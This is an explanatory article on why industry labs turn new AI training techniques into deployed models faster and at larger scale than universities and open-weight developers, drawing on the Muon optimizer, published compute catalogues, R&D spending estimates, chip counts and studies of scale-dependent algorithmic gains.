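# Why industry labs put new AI ideas to use faster than universities and open-source developers

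## What does it mean to exploit an AI idea, and who does it?

Exploiting an idea in artificial intelligence (AI) means turning a technique that works in an experiment into a capability that many people use. Most of these techniques improve large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A technique may be a new design for the model, a better rule for adjusting it during training, or a new way to produce training data. Universities, companies and individuals publish such techniques, but the models that the public uses come mostly from companies. The most capable models come from a few labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

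Compute is the computing power used to develop, train or run a model. Developers measure a training run's compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. By a standard approximation, training takes six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads.

### One technique from experiment to product

Muon is an optimizer, a rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. Muon keeps a running sum of recent corrections, M, which factors into UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the strength of the correction in each. It drops Σ and applies UVᵀ, so that a few strong directions don't dominate the update. A few rounds of matrix multiplication approximate UVᵀ well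 enough.

Muon began with small experiments. Jordan, Jin and colleagues released it as free code in *Muon optimizer* (2024) and reported that models learned over 30% more efficiently from their data, for under 3% more running time. One test was a public contest to match GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, in the shortest training time. *Muon* (Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method made the record 1.35 times faster, and that $175 of compute was enough to reach the level of the largest GPT-2. Muon and several other changes have since helped cut the contest run from 45 minutes to three on eight Nvidia H100 chips, according to a copy of the contest's page in Ecosyste.ms' *modded-nanogpt*. A three-minute run uses roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Work of this kind takes a few rented chips, public data and people who understand the mathematics.

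In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), nearly all of them at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. The parameters kept growing until they were too large for the chips' number format to handle well. The team added weight decay, a standard method that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, and tested this fix on a model with 800 million parameters. The size of Muon's update also depended on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix of A rows and B columns it is √(1/max(A,B)), so large matrices learned too slowly and small ones too fast. Multiplying each update by 0.2·√max(A,B) brought it into AdamW's usual range, so the team could reuse settings already tuned for AdamW.

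With both repairs in place, they used each optimizer to train models at five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. According to the fitted curves, Muon needs about 52% as much compute as AdamW to reach the same result. AdamW's curve falls very slightly faster as compute grows, so the saving may not stay near half in runs thousands of times larger. They then trained a 16-billion-parameter model called Moonlight with Muon, and a matching model with AdamW. Partway through training, Moonlight scored 37.2 on a programming test and the AdamW model scored 29.3. The two were level on a broad knowledge test, and the AdamW model was ahead on one set of reasoning problems.

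Every change of design requires more such tests. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, published in July 2026, covers models of up to 72 billion parameters and runs of about 5 × 10²² FLOP. It reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on them, but that one type of layer trained better with AdamW. Developers also have engineering to do. AdamW treats each parameter separately, so programmers can split its calculations across many chips, but Muon needs a whole matrix in one place. Liu and colleagues wrote a version that gathers the pieces of each matrix, which requires up to 25% more communication between chips, and NVIDIA built one that assigns complete layers to each group of chips. At this stage a developer needs a cluster and engineers who can write software for it.

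The next step is pretraining, the first and largest training run, in which a model learns from general data. Moonshot used Muon to pretrain Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. The run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, several million times as much compute as the contest run. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes another fault, which appeared in an earlier trial with a 53-billion-parameter model. The scores by which the model weighs the relevance of one token to another climbed past 1,000, which often makes training unstable. Moonshot's engineers added a rule that shrinks the responsible parameters whenever a score passes 100, and the full run had no sudden jumps in error. Just storing the parameters and their accumulated corrections took about 6 terabytes of memory across 256 chips.

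A pretrained model can continue text but is a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour, and the scarce input at this stage is suitable data. To teach Kimi K2 to use software tools, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools, generated over 20,000 artificial ones, and used models to simulate users, run the tools and judge the results. For programming, it built a system that could run over 10,000 isolated test environments at once. Human annotators wrote part of the grading criteria.

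Post-training also limited who could benefit from Muon. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning with Muon helped a model pretrained with Muon, but gave no clear advantage if the model was pretrained with AdamW. When they fine-tuned a public model from Alibaba, Muon scored slightly below Adam, a close relative of AdamW, on all four tests. A university group that starts from somebody else's AdamW model therefore gains little from Muon, even though the optimizer is free to download, and most of the benefit goes to those who can afford pretraining.

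Serving means running the finished model for its users. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was trained with a refined form of Muon. *Kimi K3* (2026) puts the number of parameters active at a time at 104 billion. Moonshot, writing as Kimi (2026), recommends 64 or more AI chips to run the model. Anyone may download such a model, but few can host it. Moonshot itself had to pause new subscriptions after the launch for lack of compute, according to the newsletter genaiassembling in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the only source for that detail.

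The product is the last stage. Kimi K3 reaches people through a phone app, a desktop program, a coding tool, a plan for organisations, and an application programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software call the model for a fee. Customers bring in revenue and show the developer what to work on. Kimi bases some of its internal tests on recurring problems in its users' work. It also acknowledges that K3's user experience is noticeably worse than that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models, even though K3 comes close to them on many benchmarks.

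Outsiders can follow Muon this far because Moonshot publishes technical reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. It is not publicly known whether those labs use Muon or, if they do, when they started.

### Companies, open projects and universities

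"Open source" covers two kinds of developer with very different resources. Some release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, usually without the training data or code. Most of the well-known ones come from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and Alibaba, though Meta, Google and OpenAI have also released some. Others release fully open models, which come with their weights, training data and training code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build one such family, lists the research institute Ai2, EleutherAI and the Marin project among the makers of these models. Nvidia falls between the two groups because it releases much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

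With the weights alone, a developer can run a model, adapt it and sell services built on it. To find out which ingredient made the model good, the developer also needs the data and the code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full recipe for the data. Complete releases do exist. Mozilla gives the example of a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published all of it.

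Some open-weight licences also carry commercial terms. Kimi K3's licence, Lambert notes, requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Most open-weight developers are themselves companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have clusters, engineers and paying customers, and they take an idea through the same stages as OpenAI does, with less money. Comparing "industry" with "open source" therefore often means comparing richer companies with poorer ones. DeepSeek estimates that its own V4 model is three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning.

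Universities can invent a technique and test it on small and sometimes mid-sized models, but they seldom have the chips for a large pretraining run or a product with millions of users. Fully open projects are closer to universities than to Moonshot in this respect. *Study*, Eastwood's article for MIT's business school on a 2023 paper in *Science*, reports that academia and industry shared AI research about evenly until the early 2000s. By the time of the paper, the largest models of any given year came from industry 96% of the time.

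### What a count of models measures

The AI Index counted 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations between the two, and two from elsewhere. OpenAI had the most with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Alibaba releases many of its models as open weights, so the industry figure does not separate closed developers from open ones. Counting published training code comes closer to separating them. Developers released the code as open source for 4 of the 95 models and withheld it for 80.

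Stanford HAI takes its list from the research group Epoch AI and warns that it is not a census. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of several tests, including more than 5,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million (or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is more), more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognised task, and historical importance. Epoch AI's staff may add other models at their discretion. The dataset's front page, Epoch AI's *AI Models*, gives the citation threshold as 1,000. The cost and user tests inherently favour companies. A university group can still qualify through citations or performance, but citations take years to build up, which counts against academic models from the latest year.

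An entry must be a trained model, so ideas alone are not eligible. Epoch AI excludes a historically important theoretical work on learning machines because no trained model came with it. Muon cannot appear either, because it is an optimizer and not a model, however many of the listed models depend on it.

One model can also combine dozens of ideas from different places. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses Muon, the transformer design of 2017, a 2021 method for routing tokens to different parts of the network, and hyper-connections, a recent way of widening the links between layers. As with Muon, DeepSeek had to fix hyper-connections before they would work at scale, because training became unstable when many layers used them. A count of models credits DeepSeek with one entry and leaves out the outside inventors. It also misses the refinements that labs adopt from each other. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*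 (2026) adopts a version of Muon that treats each attention head, a small unit within a layer, separately, and cites the same finding in models from Z.ai and Moonshot.

The AI Index count shows who finishes large or widely used models. This is evidence that labs exploit ideas at larger scale, in bigger models and for more people. People often confuse that claim with the claim that labs exploit ideas faster, meaning that less time passes between the first demonstration of a technique and its wide use. Evidence of scale, such as 87 models out of 95, doesn't measure that delay.

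The first developer to use an idea may not be the one that uses it at the largest scale. Muon was published in 2024, and Moonshot had used it in Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, by July 2025. DeepSeek's first flagship model with Muon followed in 2026, but its pretraining took about three times as many FLOP as Kimi K2's. A university could have tried Muon on a small model the day the code appeared, before either company had trained a large one with it. But when a technique helps only in large models, or when users cannot benefit until somebody has paid for the pretraining and the servers, a developer that cannot afford them will be late however quickly it understood the idea.

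## How much computing does it take to invent an idea, and how much to make it work at full scale?

Many of the techniques in current language models came from experiments that would fit on one machine. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models from 2024 whose developers described their training in detail. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and wanted to know whether governments could slow the development of new techniques by limiting compute.

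For each technique, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. The catalogue also records the hardware's speed in FLOP per second, since a technique can need many chips at once but very little total arithmetic. ZeRO, for example, divides the memory that training requires among many chips. It doesn't change the model's mathematics, so a few training steps are enough to check it, but its inventors used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 techniques took a negligible number of FLOP.

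Barnett then worked out that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the techniques, as would a limit equal to the compute used to train the full-size GPT-2 of 2019. FlashAttention, from a university group, reorders the calculations that relate tokens to each other so that the chip moves less data. It falls within both limits, since its experiments took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP on hardware about as fast as two and a half H100s. Seven of the 36 techniques came from universities, and the median compute for those was about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

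The two limits exclude different techniques. ZeRO, for example, meets the FLOP limit but exceeds the chip limit, and only a little over a third of the techniques in the catalogue would have met both. Recent techniques are also much less likely to meet the limits than old ones. Byte-pair encoding, a 2015 method of cutting text into tokens, took 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. All eight techniques from 2024 took more FLOP than GPT-2's training, and seven of them took more than 6 × 10²². However, five of those eight came from DeepSeek itself, which had a cluster available and good reason to test on large models. As Barnett notes, developers tend to cite their own work, so the recent entries may overstate how much computing a new technique needs.

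Excluding techniques that used negligible compute, the compute used for a new technique grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). The compute that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain a small part of the rise. If compute and hardware speed keep growing at these rates until 2028, the median technique will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware as fast as about 1,000 H100s.

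These figures cover published successes and leave out failed experiments and early trials, so the inventors used more compute than the catalogue shows. They may have needed less, though, because researchers with fewer chips would have run smaller tests and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. The catalogue also omits post-training, unpublished work at closed labs such as OpenAI, and most later tests of whether a technique still helps in a bigger model. Those tests can take more compute than the invention. For example, the experiments that produced fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to supply the missing text between two passages, took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek's own check of the method took another 8.6 × 10²².

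### The Transformer and a frontier training run

The Transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models. A Google team introduced it in 2017 with a set of translation models, and trained all of them on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Barnett puts the total at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including the tests of variants. The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The ratio is

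5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 12.5 million.

A machine with eight H100s, working at 40% of its peak speed, could repeat every experiment in the Transformer paper in about three and a half hours, but it would need about 5,000 years to train Grok 4. The largest models of 2026 probably took even more compute. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming hardware equal to 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of peak speed. That would be about 25 million times the compute needed for the Transformer paper's experiments, or twice the ratio for Grok 4.

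Compute became much cheaper in the eight years between the Transformer and Grok 4, so a comparison within one year is fairer. The trend in the catalogue implies that the median new technique of 2025 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP to develop, excluding those that took negligible FLOP. Grok 4 took roughly 8,000 times as much. This gap has been widening because the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the compute used to develop new techniques has grown only about 2.5-fold a year.

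### Why experiments cost more than the final run

A company does many other runs between an inventor's small test and a released model. Few of them cost as much as the final run, but together they cost several times more. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies divided their spending on compute for research and development. The final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The rest went on experiments of various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

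Z.ai and MiniMax had to publish their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025. To estimate what the final runs cost, Denain and Wu used the formula

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, and a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The estimates use a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run of Kimi K2's size (3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) would take about 3.4 million chip-hours and cost about $6.7 million on Nvidia H800s at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

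OpenAI has not published such accounts, so Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion. About $500 million of this went to final runs. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that $500 million, as its final run used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months.

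MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the estimated cost of MiniMax's final runs, and may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the share to 12.2%, but the R&D total still includes the work on those models. Z.ai's published total covers only the compute it rents, so its true share is probably below 12.3%. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can skip experiments that others have already done. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally.

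The share of spending also differs from the share of FLOP. During research, chips sit idle between runs and while engineers look for faults, whereas a company tunes its final run to keep every chip busy. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs' 9.6% of spending would correspond to about 18% of FLOP, still a small part of the total.

Direct measurements at the research institute Ai2 support this. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, tracked the chips that Ai2 used to build Olmo 3, a family of fully open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours, or 82.2%, and 80.9% of the electricity the chips used. Because idle chips draw less power, the similar share of electricity means that idle time can explain little of development's large share of chip-hours. At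 the prices that Denain and Wu assumed, the 8.34 million hours would cost between $12.5 million and $25 million. Ai2 used another 4.9 million chip-hours on a public supercomputer to generate training data.

For an earlier generation of Ai2's models, development took only about half of the compute. Those models had essentially one stage to get right, pretraining, while Olmo 3 has at least six, and each needs its own search for good data and settings. Development accounted for 68.5% of the compute in Olmo 3's pretraining, where the final run is very long. It accounted for 97.5% in mid-training, when the model reads a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text, because the team tried many mixtures before choosing one for a short final run.

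Testing new post-training ideas now takes a lot of computing as well. Olmo 3 comes in an ordinary version and a reasoning version, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. Post-training the larger reasoning model took 17 times as much energy as post-training its ordinary counterpart. Most of the energy went on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards correct answers. The attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens each, and producing them used 87% of the energy. A researcher with a new idea for this stage therefore has to generate huge numbers of long answers to find out whether it works.

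A more original project needs more experiments. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the training logs of Moshi, a model from the French lab Kyutai that listens and speaks in real time. The project took about 3 million chip-hours, with less than 4% going to the final runs. Total compute was about 6.5 times that of the final run for Moshi's fairly standard language model, and about 40 times for its main speech model. Developers of language models can predict how a large model will perform by fitting a curve to results from small ones. Speech-to-speech models had no such well-tested curves, so Kyutai had to do more of its testing at full size.

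In the logs, design and tuning account for 71% of the compute used outside the language model, and debugging and failed runs for almost 14%. Another 11% was used for safety analyses and ablations, which are tests that remove or change one part of a model to see what difference it makes. Kyutai discarded 42% of its runs, but most of those were short. Long runs made up 13% of the total and used 89% of the compute.

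Developers pay for long runs because short ones can mislead. Muon's growing parameters and runaway attention scores appeared only when Moonshot tried the method on larger models. Comparing even small changes to a model's design can take many sizeable runs. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) trained 26 models to examine how seemingly minor choices affect a model's later ability to handle long texts. The training took about 170,000 H100-hours, or more than two years on a machine with eight H100s, not counting preliminary experiments.

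A company with a large data centre can quickly test whether an idea works at full scale. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. The original run took OpenAI 90 to 100 days. A lab with a site like this could compare 23 variants of an idea in a month, each at the scale of the best model of 2023. This matters most for techniques whose benefit grows with scale.

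### Chips at the leading labs and at universities

AI chips differ in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing capacity. The table gives December 2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Lab | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
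| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how either company divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses. The evidence on OpenAI is better because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because newer chips also do more work per watt, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in those two years.

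The labs need many of these chips to serve their users. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving in 2025. If the same split held in December, about 870,000 H100-equivalents were available for R&D. In 2024, OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on serving. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025. R&D compute was Anthropic's largest expense, ahead of staff and all other costs together.

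There are fewer figures for universities. *$100K or 100 Days*, by Khandelwal and colleagues, surveyed academic AI researchers in 2024. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still cited the survey's findings that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual chips for AI) at a time and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Newer evidence comes from the hardware that researchers describe in their papers, but this only shows what a project used, and the researchers may have had access to more.

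*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. The median paper used four GPUs, and most projects used between one and eight. Few papers give these details, so the researchers also surveyed 229 lead authors. They could compare the published GPU count with the author's own account for 140 papers, and in 65 of these the authors had used more GPUs than they published. Some had left experiments out of the paper. University and company projects used broadly similar numbers of GPUs, though companies dominated among the projects with the fastest hardware. Published papers therefore give little idea of how much compute a leading lab uses, since it may never publish its largest experiments.

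*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extends the record to 2025 for three leading language-processing conferences. Among papers with usable figures, the median peak speed of the hardware rose from 91 trillion FLOP per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to four Nvidia A100s. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count used nine or more. Papers with company authors had faster hardware, so the median for university groups alone is probably lower. The overall median grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, compared with 2.14 for the techniques that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

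Four A100s at 40% of peak speed could repeat the Transformer experiments in less than a day. Seven of the techniques in Barnett's catalogue took more than 10²³ FLOP, which would keep the same four chips busy for more than six years. OpenAI's R&D computing capacity is roughly 700,000 times that of four A100s. Many teams share it, so a single project's advantage is much smaller, but a company can assign a large part of its chips to one promising technique.

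Researchers can still produce influential work on small machines. Chen and colleagues found that papers using ten times as much hardware ranked only 3.5 percentage points higher by citations, after controlling for topic, year and conference. Most highly cited papers were outside the top fifth by hardware. However, citations measure a paper's influence on other researchers, and a technique can be cited many times before anyone has tried it in a large model.

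Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading labs in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By then manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, but buyers had not installed all of them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five labs' combined 6.1 million made up 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the labs' share was 51%.

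The remaining chips are mostly used for other work, such as running recommendation systems for social media, models for images, biology and robotics, and services built on open-weight language models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, and rent some of it to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A university could rent from the same suppliers, but its main obstacle is money. At $2 per chip-hour, the 26 models in *Cracks in the Foundation* would cost about $340,000, so some groups depend on publicly funded clusters such as the one Ai2 and its partners have brought online.

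Competition for rented chips has grown since those estimates. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before, and Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. Epoch AI considers demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause, and universities that rent chips face the same market.

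## Does more computing make the same idea worth more?

A better training method saves compute. Some methods save the same proportion in small and large runs. Others save a larger proportion as runs get bigger, so the developers with the most chips benefit most from these, and a small group may not even be able to tell that they work.

Researchers measure the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for a given performance. Moonshot's result for Muon corresponds to a gain of about 1.9 over AdamW. One number is enough only if the gain is the same at every scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches some performance with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). With a gain of 10 at C = 10²⁰ FLOP, the new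 method needs only 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the old one.

### When the gain is constant and when it grows

Suppose a developer trains a series of models with one method, using more compute each time. The loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token, usually falls along a curve of the form

L = E + a·C^(−b).

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The number a sets how high the curve starts, and the exponent b sets how steeply it falls. With b = 0.1, ten times as much compute removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss, L − E.

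Let the old method have the values a₁ and b₁ and the new one a₂ and b₂. Both learn from the same kind of text, so E is the same for both. The two methods perform equally well when

a₂·(C/f)^(−b₂) = a₁·C^(−b₁),

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₂) · C^(1 − b₁/b₂).

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. If the new method has the larger exponent, the power is positive and the gain grows with compute. If it has the smaller exponent, the gain shrinks, and in a large enough run the new method is worse than the old one. Muon had a smaller exponent than AdamW, so its gain would shrink, though very slowly.

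A gain that grows with computing can also start below one, so that the new method does worse than the old one in small experiments but better in large ones. A researcher with a few chips would then have good reason to reject it.

### The LSTM and the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, measured both kinds of gain for ideas that entered language models between 2012 and 2023. They began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

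| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers in each layer before its main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, an older optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09 |
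| Different schedules for the size of the updates | under 1.05 |

These gains do not multiply. The team also built a "retro" Transformer with four components changed back to early versions. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern design would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the team measured a figure of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of each design suit each other, so a single old part does more harm in a modern model than it did in an early one. Combining the gains from separate papers can therefore exaggerate what a developer would get by adopting all the changes.

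The larger gain came from the Transformer itself. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. A Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones. The team trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. By the formula above, the Transformer's gain grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so the gain almost doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

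The Transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a stricter threshold of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute of 2017's models gives a gain of about 77. The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the component changes made since 2017 are worth roughly the same at any scale. Switching the optimizer from AdamW to plain gradient descent also left the exponent almost unchanged.

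The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who trains a larger model must train it on less text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Researchers later traced the 2020 error partly to the small size of the models in the original tests.

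Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older rule would waste if DeepMind's formula for the loss is true. They did not train models to measure the gain. For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the older rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Switching to the Chinchilla rule at that scale gives a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency. Near 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules are about equally good, so a group working at that scale would have gained almost nothing from the correction. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the same formula gives a gain of more than 40-fold. The historical benefit is hard to establish because it is unclear how many developers followed the older rule closely.

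The team then combined the gains for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they take as representative of notable models in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction 3.7. Everything else contributed 2.6, including a factor of two, taken from other studies, for models that run only some of their parameters on each token. The product is about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, their shares are shares of the logarithm, and the two that grow with scale account for

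log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) = 88%.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law, the traditional rule of thumb for chip progress, would give over ten years.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips. The factor of 3,360 comes from extending the fitted curves by about five powers of ten. Even the gain of 29 relies on some extrapolation, because training the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual six-FLOP approximation, and the fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need several times that to reach a loss of 4.4.

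Small errors in the exponents become large when extrapolated this far. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the total in every case. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. All the models processed passages of only 128 tokens, so the experiments could not show how well either design handles long texts.

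Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used results published in 2017 to check the gain at a larger scale, comparing the original Transformer with the best translation systems of its time. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and did at least as well as a system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as much. The larger one took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and performed about as well as a group of models that together took 1.2 × 10²¹, about 52 times as much. The systems came from different teams and were tuned differently, but these ratios are of the same order as the extrapolated gain of 77. No comparable check exists at 10²² FLOP or above, because nobody has trained an LSTM with that much compute.

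Anson Ho accepts that scale matters but doubts the exact numbers. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho explains that most estimates of algorithmic progress assume parallel curves. Earlier work led by Ho had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. If the curves are not parallel, part of that gain came from using the same few ideas in larger runs. Ho also objects that the gain might grow at a different rate at larger scales, where nobody has tested it. And models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which Ho thinks better data explains more easily.

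Byrnes (2026) goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, estimates that changes to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have brought less than about a tenfold gain since 2018. One of Byrnes's examples shows how a single old idea can look like steady progress. Suppose the Transformer's gain over the LSTM is N at 2018 scale and 10N at 2025 scale. If developers switched in 2018 and then built larger models without inventing anything new, an analyst who assumed a constant gain would credit them with a further tenfold improvement in algorithms.

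Lab leaders describe a faster flow of ideas. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements, often worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. He guessed that together they gave about a fourfold gain each year. Byrnes suspects that this estimate includes some double counting. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation may fall from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. Its engineers may then bring utilisation back to 60%. The company could record that as a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods, but an outsider would see only a larger cluster running as efficiently as before. Outsiders can't check whether Byrnes is right, because the labs keep most of these improvements secret.

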